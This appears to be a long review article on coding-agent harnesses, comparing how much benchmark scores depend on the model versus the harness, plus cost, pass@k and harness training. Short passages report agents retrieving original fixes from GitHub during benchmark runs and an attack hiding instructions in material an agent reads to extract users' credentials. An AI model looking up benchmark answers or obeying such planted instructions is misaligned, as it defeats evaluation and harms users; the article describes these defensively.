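A developer can find out cheaply whether a checker is needed by running the plain agent on the real task several times. If it succeeds every time, continuous checks will mostly add cost. If it sometimes fails on details that a test could catch, as Luna did, the checks are likely to be worth their cost. Subagents make more sense for large, hard jobs that have clearly separate parts, and where a few more points or a faster result justify several times the cost. Two requests that affect the same lines should go to one agent, or to two agents working one after the other. Developers should retest these choices with each new model, since the gain from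 subagents on hard tasks fell by two-thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

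## How large is the harness's effect compared with the model's?

Two papers measured how much coding agents' scores vary with the model and with the harness, with nearly opposite results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) found that the harness caused about eight times as much variance as the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) found that the model caused about nine times as much as the harness. Both can be right, because the ratio depends on which models and harnesses the researchers compare.

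### Two opposite ratios

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the harness often affects performance more than the model does. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The table gives the average share of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
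| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance within a row measures how much one model's score changes with the harness, and the variance within a column measures how much scores in one harness change with the model. The row variances averaged 18.48 and the column variances averaged 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

The researchers chose these models because their scores were close on a public leaderboard, so results were unlikely to vary much between models. They also built the harnesses to differ. The minimal one never shortened the history, retried a failed call or checked the agent's work. The full one did all three, and could also detect repeated actions and return to an earlier state. The comparison is a fair test of a claim about similar models, and the paper doesn't present the ratio of 7.8 as a general figure. Comparing a small, cheap model with a leading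 one would give a very different ratio.

Dan and colleagues ran three open models on 642 programming tasks in each of three harnesses that programmers already use: mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model explained 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between attempts that neither the model nor the harness explained.

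The harness explains only 0.3% of the variance between attempts, which corresponds to a gap of 3 percentage points between the best harness's average score (95.2%) and the worst one's (92.2%). The share is small because each attempt either succeeds or fails, so individual results vary far more than the harnesses' averages do.

Two of the three models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, solved 96% to 98% of the tasks in every harness, which left almost no room for a better harness to help. The third, Inkling, solved 84% to 92% and accounts for nearly all of both the model effect and the harness effect. Based on the published scores, the model and the harness would each explain less than 0.1% of the variance if Inkling were excluded.

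### Where the large effects came from

One of the most cited figures for the effect of harnesses is a 23.8-point gap reported in the first version of *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Six harnesses each ran eight models on 106 tasks from office work, programming and data analysis. NanoBot averaged 76.2 out of 100 and OpenClaw 52.4. The score included another model's judgement of how well the agent had worked, but the gap in task completion rates alone was nearly as large, 81.6% compared with 60.0%.

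The revised version has 300 tasks, ten newer models, seven harnesses and a different scoring method. On the 274 tasks that don't depend on images, NanoBot fell from first place to last, and OpenClaw rose to the middle. The best and worst harnesses were only about 7 points apart on average. For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points.

The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39 points. Goose has no separate tool for reading text files. Qwen kept calling one anyway, while other models read the files through the shell. This explains only some of the failures in Goose. In other tasks, Qwen worked out what to do but never wrote the required files.

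A poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can create an even larger gap. SWE-bench grades a patch, a file listing the changed lines of code, which general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw don't normally produce. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) first gave OpenClaw a minimal adapter that required the model to write the patch as text in its final reply. Small errors in line numbers or spacing often made the patch unusable, and the agent solved 19.3% of the tasks. With a full adapter, the model edited the files and ordinary software generated the patch. The same model in the same harness then solved 71.2%. (The first version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.) A low score with the minimal adapter is therefore very weak evidence of how well OpenClaw can program.

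Zheng and colleagues wrote full adapters for seven harnesses and ran each combination of harness and model three times, and they still found substantial gaps. The best and worst harnesses were 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 points apart with GLM 5.1 and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Hermes Agent had the highest average with all three models, so some harnesses may be better than others in general, at least for repairing software. But a single weak harness can account for much of a gap. Excluding GenericAgent and a modified version of it reduces the gap with DeepSeek's model from 10.2 to 5.6 points.

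Changing the harness had a large effect on one strong model's score on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent reruns the code of a published scientific paper and answers questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark team's own harness and 78% in Claude Code. The score rose to 95% after the team accepted eight correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected and removed one task because its data was no longer online. The harness therefore accounted for 36 points of the 53-point increase, and the grading corrections for the other 17.

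Switching to Claude Code also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4's from 33% to 47%, but Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions in the team's own harness helped older models but hindered newer ones. Neither explanation accounts for the gain by Sonnet 4, which is an older model.

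### Studies that found little difference

Most comparisons of harnesses leave out a simple control: running the same model in the same harness again to see how much the score changes. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) includes it. Liu and Han ran seven models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They used the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and, for four of the models, 447 others.

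On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when averaged over the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. For each model, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points between them. The scores were this close even though Claude Code has specialised tools and a long system prompt, while mini-SWE-agent offers only a shell. On the 45 hardest tasks, no harness was reliably better on average, and each of the three had the highest score with at least one model.

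Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from solved to unsolved, or the reverse, between two runs. On the hardest tasks, the median share that changed was 13% when they reran the same setup, 13% when they changed the harness, and 26% when they changed the model. They found no sign that a harness won the same tasks again in a second run, which would be expected if some tasks could be solved only with that harness.

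The two notable exceptions both involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses. It ended 34 attempts when the model's reply reached the maximum length, and 33 of those attempts failed. Claude Code instead asks the model to continue. Giving OpenCode the same prompt raised its success rate on the affected tasks only from 58.5% to 63.4%. That increase could be chance, so the cut-off replies may not fully explain the gap. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, but the two were about equal on the larger set.

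Other comparisons also found small differences. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes HarnessTax, a study in which researchers at UC Berkeley and Arena ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 60 tasks, three times each. The choice of harness changed success rates by only a few points. On Arjmandi's private tasks, harnesses differed by about 1 point, and METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own simpler harnesses. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain when the model was fixed, although token use nearly doubled.

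Some larger gaps in other studies may come from agents looking up the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, 312 of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the original fix from GitHub. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, versus 71% for attempts that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked the internet. If a comparison leaves the network open, a harness with a convenient web tool can appear better at programming.

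### Model and harness side by side

The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst model within one harness, and between the best and worst harness with one model. Where a study has several such gaps, because it tested more than one harness or model, the table gives their range.

| Study | Models | Gap between models | Gap between harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 with similar scores | 2.5 to 5.0 | 8.5 to 13.0 |
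| Dan and colleagues | 3 open models | 6.1 to 12.5 | 0.9 to 7.5 |
| Yao and colleagues, revised version | 10 | 11 to 46 | 5.0 to 9.5, and 39.2 for one model |
| Liu and Han, larger set | 4 | 22 to 27 | 1.8 to 9.2 |
| Liu and Han, hardest tasks | 7 | 51 to 60 | 3.7 to 14.4 |

The gap between harnesses is usually 1 to 15 points, though a few gaps are much larger. The gap between models varies far more, because some researchers compared near equals and others compared a small open model with one of the best available. *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Liu and Han cite, fits the same pattern. Its scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model.

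Moving from a weak model to a leading one will therefore almost always help more than changing the harness. But for a company choosing between several leading models, the harness can matter as much as the model or more. Zhang and colleagues report that the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from switching to Claude Code.

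The effect also depends on how well the harness suits the task. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming problems in SWE-agent, a harness built for such work, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. The harnesses in Liu and Han's study are all established programming products, so none was likely to perform that badly. A shell is also enough for most software repairs. When a model needs something a shell can't provide, such as its own earlier reasoning in the ARC-AGI-3 games, a different harness can raise even a very strong model's score by 37 points.

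### How large a difference can chance produce?

Suppose an agent solves about half of 63 tasks, the number that Li and colleagues took from Terminal-Bench 4. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 63) for one run, or 6.3 percentage points. For the difference between two independent runs, one with each harness, it is √2 times as large, or about 9 points. A difference of up to two standard errors, or 18 points, would not be unusual even if the two harnesses were equally good.

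In practice both harnesses attempt the same tasks, many of which are easy for both or too hard for both. Only tasks with different outcomes affect the difference in scores, so comparing the results task by task reduces the noise. If two equally good harnesses disagree on a share *d* of *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(*d*/*n*). With Liu and Han's figure of 13% for *d* and 63 tasks, it is √(0.13 / 63), or 4.5 points. This is half the standard error without pairing, but a difference of less than about 9 points could still be chance.

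For two different models, which disagreed on 26% of tasks, the same formula gives 6.4 points. Claude Opus 5's 8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands could therefore easily be luck, but the 27-point drop when Opus 5 was moved from OpenHands to PI is too large for that. These are rough estimates because the disagreement rates come from a different benchmark.

Small tests also often miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. Many advertised gains are smaller than 5 points. For example, Zhipu AI claims that its ZCode harness beats Claude Code by 2.4 points with Zhipu's own model.

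Even a large test can give a misleading result if researchers run it only once. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode was 3.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, its lead was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

Noise also makes Zhang and colleagues' ratio unreliable, because it accounts for most of the variance between models that they divide by. If two runs of one model disagree on 13% of tasks, chance alone would give three identical models an average variance of about 2.2 in this experiment. The measured variance was 2.37, so the three models may have been equally good. The variance between harnesses was 18.48, far above 2.2, so the harness effect is probably real.

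### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Small models can depend heavily on the harness. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested models that run on an ordinary computer. Their harness checks the files an agent has produced and prevents the agent from finishing if the checks fail. Across four open models, it scored 0.886 out of 1, while three other harnesses scored between 0.405 and 0.631. The gap was wider with the smallest model, where their harness scored 0.821 and the best alternative scored 0.271.

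The other harnesses mostly failed because the agents stopped too early. In 53 of their 54 runs with the smallest model, the agent stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the benchmark, which may favour their system. But when they switched off five of the six checks and tested the harness on tasks they had not used during development, the score fell by 0.152, so the checks seem to help.

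The evidence for a trend is weaker among larger models. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) analysed data from Ramp, a company that ran programming agents both in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a shell. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8 points in the generic harness, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4.

Across 13 models, those that scored higher on an index of general ability tended to lose less. The index explained about 30% of the variation in losses, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Two models with almost the same score could still differ greatly, with Muse Wonder (41) losing 0.8 points and GPT-6.1 Terra (42) losing 9.8. Native harnesses also differ in quality, so a small loss may mean that the model is flexible or that its own harness adds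 little.

Yao and colleagues found a stronger relationship in their revised study, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and how much that score varied between harnesses. Part of this correlation is built in, because failing badly in one harness, as Qwen3.8-27B did in Goose, both lowers a model's average and widens its range.

Liu and Han tested one strong model, Claude Opus 5, more directly by changing Claude Code. The model normally solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hardest tasks. It solved 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, 34 without the shell, and 34 in a year-old release of Claude Code. A model this capable can evidently do without any one of these features.

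But several strong models have been among the most sensitive to the harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that involve several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. GLM-5.1, a weaker model, scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 gained far more from Claude Code than the older Sonnet 4 did, and in Starace's GAIA experiment, Opus 4.7 had the widest gap between harnesses on the harder questions.

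Results from different years don't settle the matter either. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5's scores on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard ranged from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex, a gap of 15.7 points. GPT-6 Astra's scores in five harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4 spanned 11 points. The smaller gap may not reflect progress, because the tasks and harnesses also changed, and 11 points on 63 tasks isn't far beyond what chance could produce.

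Models can depend on their harnesses in different ways, which may help explain these results. A strong model needs fewer conveniences because it can replace a missing edit tool with a shell command or set its own time limit. But it can't recover reasoning the harness has deleted or continue a run the harness has ended. Training may also make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another, while models without this training varied far less. Claude's results on PolyWorkBench could have a similar cause, though nobody outside Anthropic can easily check how the company trained it.

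When a model solves almost every task with every harness, as Kimi K3 did in Dan and colleagues' study, its scores can't differ much between harnesses. The same model might depend on its harness much more on harder tasks.

### The effect on cost

The choice of harness can change the cost of a task without clearly changing the success rate. Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks and found that the most expensive harness, Claude Code, cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest, OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that chance could explain. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. But with Claude Opus 5.5, all three harnesses cost nearly the same.

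Most of an agent's tokens are input that the harness resends with every call. If the fixed part (the system prompt and tool descriptions) has *f* tokens and each step adds *r* tokens to the history, call number *k* sends *f* + *r*(*k* − 1) tokens. Over *n* calls, the total is

*nf* + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2.

The fixed part of the input, which is sent with every call, has 829 tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 16,581 in Claude Code. Over 50 calls that each add 1,000 tokens to the history, mini-SWE-agent sends about 1.27 million tokens and Claude Code about 2.05 million. Claude Code's fixed part is 20 times as long, but its total is only 62% higher because both harnesses also send 1.225 million tokens of history. Over 200 calls, its total would be 16% higher.

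On long tasks, the number of steps and the number of tokens each step adds therefore matter more than the length of the system prompt. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps and added about 1,037 tokens per step, while Claude Code averaged 104 steps and added about 1,308. The formula gives roughly 10.4 million tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.7 million for Claude Code, so the harness with the shortest prompt would use more. These estimates assume that the harness never shortens the history, but Claude Code does so when the history gets long enough.

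The bill also depends on how the provider charges for repeated text. DeepSeek charges about 3% of the normal input price for text that its servers have recently processed, and the provider of GLM-5.3-Flash charges about 29%. At DeepSeek's prices, mini-SWE-agent's extra steps made almost no difference to the cost, which was 1.02 yuan per attempt compared with 0.98 for Claude Code.

Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running all 350 tasks cost $12 in GenericAgent, which solved 71.5% of them, and $36 in Hermes Agent, which solved 81.7%. ZeroClaw cost $99 and solved 76.1%.

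## Does a better harness add ability or bring out ability the model already has?

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in one harness and 78% in another, with the same weights. The second harness may have let the model use ability it already had. But a better harness can also give the model something new, such as a document the old harness never retrieved.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) defines elicitation as an agent succeeding more often at tasks it could already solve some of the time, and expansion as an agent solving tasks it could not solve before. Either can raise pass@1.

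### Measuring the difference with pass@k

To separate elicitation from expansion, researchers run each task many times. If an agent attempts each of *N* tasks *n* times and succeeds *c*ᵢ times on task *i*, the standard estimate is

pass@k = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [1 − C(*n* − *c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random all failed, so one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one succeeded. In this invented example, three harnesses each get ten runs at four tasks.

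| Harness | Successes on tasks A, B, C and D | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 20% | 57% | 75% |
| More reliable | 10, 8, 6, 0 | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Broader | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 20% | 69% | 100% |

The more reliable harness triples pass@1, but its lead over the original shrinks to 18 points at five attempts and disappears at ten, because it still does not solve task D. This improvement is only elicitation, meaning the harness brings out ability the model already has. The broader harness has the same pass@1 as the original but solves task D once, which counts as expansion because it adds an ability.

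The method has limits. An agent that solves a task once in a thousand attempts has an 88% chance of failing all 128 attempts, so an agent that never solved a task in testing may still be able to solve it. Guessing can also inflate pass@k when there are few possible answers.

### How Meta-Harness rewrites a harness

To study the gains from better harnesses, Kim, Seo and colleagues needed a consistent way to produce them. They used a method from Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, in which a coding agent rewrites the harness around a model whose weights stay fixed. It works in rounds:

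1. The system scores a few existing harnesses on a set of practice tasks. It saves their code, their scores and full records of their runs in a folder.
2. The coding agent searches the folder, works out why earlier harnesses failed, and writes one or more new ones.
3. The system checks that the new code works, scores it on the same tasks, and adds the results to the folder.

A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The best ones then get a final test on tasks that the search did not use.

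Giving the coding agent the full records made a large difference in a text-classification experiment. The best harness reached 56.7% accuracy with the full records, compared with 41.3% when the agent had only code and scores, and 38.7% when it had code, scores and written summaries of the runs. One evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of records, far more than fits in a context window, so the agent opens only the files it selects. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round.

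The harness that Meta-Harness found by search averaged 48.6% on test questions from three classification datasets, compared with 40.9% for the best harness designed by people, while using less than a quarter as much added context. Some improvements to a harness also carry over to other models. A mathematics harness found by the search raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used.

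### One attempt and 64 attempts

Kim, Seo and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the coding agent. One of their tests was LawBench, in which a model reads a description of a criminal case and names the charges. The original harness put randomly chosen solved cases in the prompt, while the optimised one searched the same pool for relevant information. The models tested were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, open models from OpenAI with about 20 and 120 billion parameters.

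| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 20B, original | 18.9% | 53% |
| 20B, optimised | 44.0% | 56% |
| 120B, original | 28.0% | 60% |
| 120B, optimised | 38.7% | 59% |

With one attempt per case, the small model in its optimised harness led the large model in the original harness by 16 points. By the eleventh attempt it had fallen behind, and at 64 attempts it trailed by 4 points. The optimised harness mostly brought out ability the small model already had. The model still solved 49 of the 53 cases it had solved at least once in the original harness, and these account for 21 of the 25 points it gained with one attempt per case. It also solved seven new cases. The disappearance of the 16-point lead is much stronger evidence than a gap of 3 or 4 points at 64 attempts, which could be chance because the test had only 100 cases.

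The small model with the better harness is still the better choice here for someone who needs one answer. Coverage matters when a test can pick out the correct attempt, or when developers want to train a model on its own successes and need at least one per task.

HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, showed a similar pattern. Overall, Qwen3-8B with an optimised harness beat the much larger Qwen3-32B with the original harness at pass@1. But the share of hard questions that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 128 attempts barely changed, from 70.7% with the original harness to between 70.7% and 73.2% with the optimised ones. Qwen3-32B solved 78.0%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions. If so, the optimised harnesses helped Qwen3-8B solve at most one more question, and it still solved at least two fewer than Qwen3-32B.

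The researchers then repeated the search with more hard questions among the practice tasks. Pass@1 on hard test questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model. Coverage stayed at 73.2%, so the agent had become more reliable on hard questions it could already sometimes solve.

An optimised harness may also suit only the tasks it was developed on. The classification harness chose its prompt by the number and length of the possible labels, and one of its prompts allowed several labels per answer. That prompt works for LawBench, where a defendant may face several charges. The harness also chose it for Banking77, a set of customer messages with exactly one correct label each, and the model sometimes gave two. On three new datasets, coverage at 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than with the original harness.

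### A page the old harness never found

One HotpotQA question illustrates expansion. Answering it required an article about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. Both harnesses allowed two searches. After the first, the original harness had the model write a follow-up query, which merely restated the question. The article never came up in 128 attempts, and the model reported that its sources didn't mention the producer. The optimised harness searched for what the first search had identified. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

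Qwen3-8B could evidently understand the article all along, so the new harness brought out an ability the model already had, without changing its weights. But the harness also expanded the set of questions the agent as a whole could answer, because no number of retries in the old harness had produced the page.

Tasks with tools offer more chances for this because each action affects what the model receives next, whereas in LawBench a harness can only choose and arrange material from a fixed pool. On AppWorld, where agents carry out jobs in simulated phone apps, optimised harnesses raised the share of hard tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. The same model also reached 92.1% in the original harness when given more reasoning effort, so the optimised harnesses offered no advantage over letting the model think longer.

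### What repeated calls can compute

Experiments with pass@k can't rule out a success on the next attempt, but a proof can, at least for an idealised model. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a harness can solve a problem that no model of a certain kind can solve in a single call.

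The problem is to decide whether a route exists between two junctions on a map of one-way streets. In each call, the model only has to check the map for a street leading directly from one junction to another. The harness keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, uses the model to check for streets leading out of them, and adds any new junctions to the list. It stops when it reaches the destination or has no streets left to check. For *N* junctions, this takes at most *N*² calls and memory proportional to *N*.

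Without the harness, the model has to decide from the whole map at once. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence in a single pass. Under standard assumptions, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. The route problem belongs to another class, NL, and if it were also in TC⁰, every problem in NL would be too. Complexity theorists conjecture that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰. If so, no such transformer can solve the route problem correctly for every map in a single pass.

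A short stretch of written reasoning doesn't help. If the model may write *c* log₂ *n* tokens about an input of length *n*, and there are *s* possible tokens, the number of different texts it could write is

*s*^(*c* log₂ *n*) = *n*^(*c* log₂ *s*).

The number of possible texts grows only as a fixed power of *n*, so a TC⁰ computation can check them all in parallel. The model with short reasoning is therefore still limited to TC⁰.

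The proof doesn't cover models that reason at length, as leading models now do. Such a model can keep its list of junctions in its own reply and search there. The theorem also concerns getting every possible map right, and a model might do well on most maps people care about. The proof does show that stored state and repeated calls can add computing power even when each call is trivial.

### When can a model take over the harness's strategy?

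If a harness adds a search strategy, developers might train the model on records of that search and then discard the harness. Gai and colleagues tested this by having very small transformers, of about 680,000 parameters, write Dyck strings (sequences of correctly nested brackets) and play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target. A harness using A*, a classic search method, solved 99% of Sokoban puzzles like those in the model's training data.

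The researchers then trained a student model, the same size as the one in the harness, to write out the whole search by itself. Students that started from the original model stayed close to its accuracy, and those trained from scratch did worse. Training longer and on twenty times as many search records barely helped.

Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest ones overtook a harness that used backtracking. When the harness used A*, they closed most of the gap, but none caught up. A simpler strategy was easier to learn, though the evidence for this is weaker. When the harness only deleted the last four brackets after an error and tried again, a student of the same size scored 97.0% on familiar Dyck strings, but the original model already scored 94.7%. The harness with a perfect error checker scored 99.6%. On less familiar strings, the student scored only about 68%, compared with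 87% for the harness.

Longer reasoning also worked. On arithmetic problems that took 20 steps, a model trained to write out 19 or 20 of them was as accurate as a harness that checked each step. Models trained to write out only a few steps were much less accurate. A model can do a harness's computation itself if its reply is long enough to include it.

The same pattern appeared with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. The harness asked for many independent solutions and had the model combine them in stages. The model scored 43.6% with 85 calls per problem and about 31% with one. A student of the same size that produced everything in one reply levelled off at around 36%, but a student with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the smaller model did with the harness. A company that can afford to run a larger model may therefore be able to drop this kind of harness,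 while one that needs a small model may have to keep it.

### Will models absorb their harnesses?

Many engineers expect later models to make most harness code unnecessary. The blog post *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that the next generation of models will absorb almost all of it, and that teams treating their harness as a permanent product will spend a year removing it. McAteer describes a cycle in which developers train a model in its harness, the model learns to do part of what the harness did, and engineers delete that part of the harness.

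Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the window and start afresh. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, so the resets became useless. Compaction, another harness feature, stayed and became more useful with later models. *Agent Harness Design* reports that, with the same compaction setup, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on the web-research test BrowseComp, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. Anthropic credits better choices about what to remember, though the later models were probably better at research too.

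*Your harness, your memory* (Chase, 2026) rejects the idea that models will absorb the harness. Chase agrees that much of the software from 2023 is no longer needed, but says developers have replaced it with other software. He argues that an agent will always need something to connect the model to tools and data, and cites the 512,000 lines of Claude Code's leaked source code as evidence. His company, LangChain, makes harness software, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. The number of lines is also poor evidence that a model needs them, since mini-swe-agent has a tiny fraction of the code and solved about as many software problems as Claude Code in Liu and Han's comparison.

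Chase's better point is that harness code can seem to be absorbed into the model when it has only moved to the company's servers, not into the weights. When OpenAI or Anthropic offers web search through its API, the search may look like part of the model, but it is a harness running on the company's servers. Codex also encrypts its compaction summaries, which work only with OpenAI's services. Customers then have less harness code of their own, but they depend more on one supplier, and that dependence is Chase's main worry.

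### Training a model inside a harness

Training can change a model's weights so that it meets some of a harness's demands. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, in each of four coding harnesses, without changing the harnesses. They placed a program between each harness and the model to record every token the model generated. When a code repair passed its tests, training made the model more likely to generate the tokens recorded for that repair. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified.

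| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The model could already repair software, since in three of the harnesses it solved about a third of the problems before training. In Codex it probably failed mostly because the tools were unfamiliar, and training taught it to use them. Most of that gain therefore looks like elicitation, though Xu and colleagues didn't measure pass@k. Training narrowed the gap between the best and worst harness from 31 points to 14, but the choice of harness still mattered, since the trained model in Codex did worse than the untrained one in Pi.

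In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), small models learned household tasks in a text-based simulator. The plainest harness gave each tool a one-line description. A richer one explained the tools in detail and listed the valid actions at every step. Training with the richer harness worked much better than adding it after training, by 22.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model with one training method. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the richer harness also beat the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the plainest one by 14.1 points.

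The richer harness got its list of valid actions directly from the simulator, an advantage that real harnesses often lack. But the researchers also tested what happens when tools change, as they often do in practice, by renaming the 13 tools and merging them into five. After training in the plain harness, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in only 2.7% of tasks with the new tools, compared with 13.5% before any training. With the other training method, 81% of the plain-harness model's calls were malformed. It kept producing names such as "GoTo", which resembled the old tool but did not exist. The model trained in the richer harness wrote valid calls 95.7% of the time, and its success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%.

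Training inside a harness can therefore leave a model dependent on that harness's details instead of making the harness unnecessary. Developers can try to avoid this by varying the harness during training. *ClawGym II* (2026) describes training a single model on attempts from several harnesses at once.

### What stays outside the weights

Strong models are also beginning to write harness code. Meta-Harness depends on this, and Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026. Their experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. It rewrote the harnesses under test but never Claude Code itself, so the results don't show that an agent can keep improving itself by rewriting its own harness.

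A model can take over smaller decisions while it works. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter tool results before they entered the context window, the model's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The model decided which results to keep, but ordinary software still had to run its code.

Memory is another example. Anthropic had Claude models play Pokémon with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two nearly identical notes about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten well-organised files, including lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. Better training improved what the model wrote down, but the facts of that game were in the files. Chase lost his email assistant's memory when somebody accidentally deleted the assistant. He rebuilt it from the same template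 and found it much worse, because he had to teach it all his preferences again. Continued training could in principle put a user's preferences into the weights, but a model with fixed weights needs to get them from somewhere else.

Permissions are the clearest case of a harness function that the model can't take over. McAteer argues that permissions stop being limits if the model enforces them on itself, because they then depend entirely on its own judgement. A model can still do some of the judging. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second Claude decides whether each command is safe, but the harness has to run that check and block any command that fails it.

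Better models can make the harness more important for security. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an early version of its agent service ran code written by Claude in the same container as users' credentials. An attacker could hide instructions in material that Claude read and trick it into revealing the credentials. Restricting what each credential allowed would have reduced the danger, but it would have relied on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with limited access, which become less safe as Claude improves. Anthropic instead moved the credentials to where code written by Claude can't reach them.

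## What does an agent's behaviour show about its model?

Moving credentials out of Claude's reach protects users regardless of what Claude might have done with them. It also makes Claude harder to judge, because an agent may leak no passwords only because it had no access to them. The same problem applies to nearly everything an agent does, since the model and the harness produce the result together.

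The idea has a modest version and a bold one. On the modest version, a single observation of an agent doesn't reveal how much of its behaviour comes from the model. On the bold version, a model has no traits of its own, and only particular agents do. A standard formula from statistics helps to separate the two. If *y* is the result of model *m* in harness *h*, then

*y* = μ + *a*ₘ + *b*ₕ + *c*ₘₕ + *e*,

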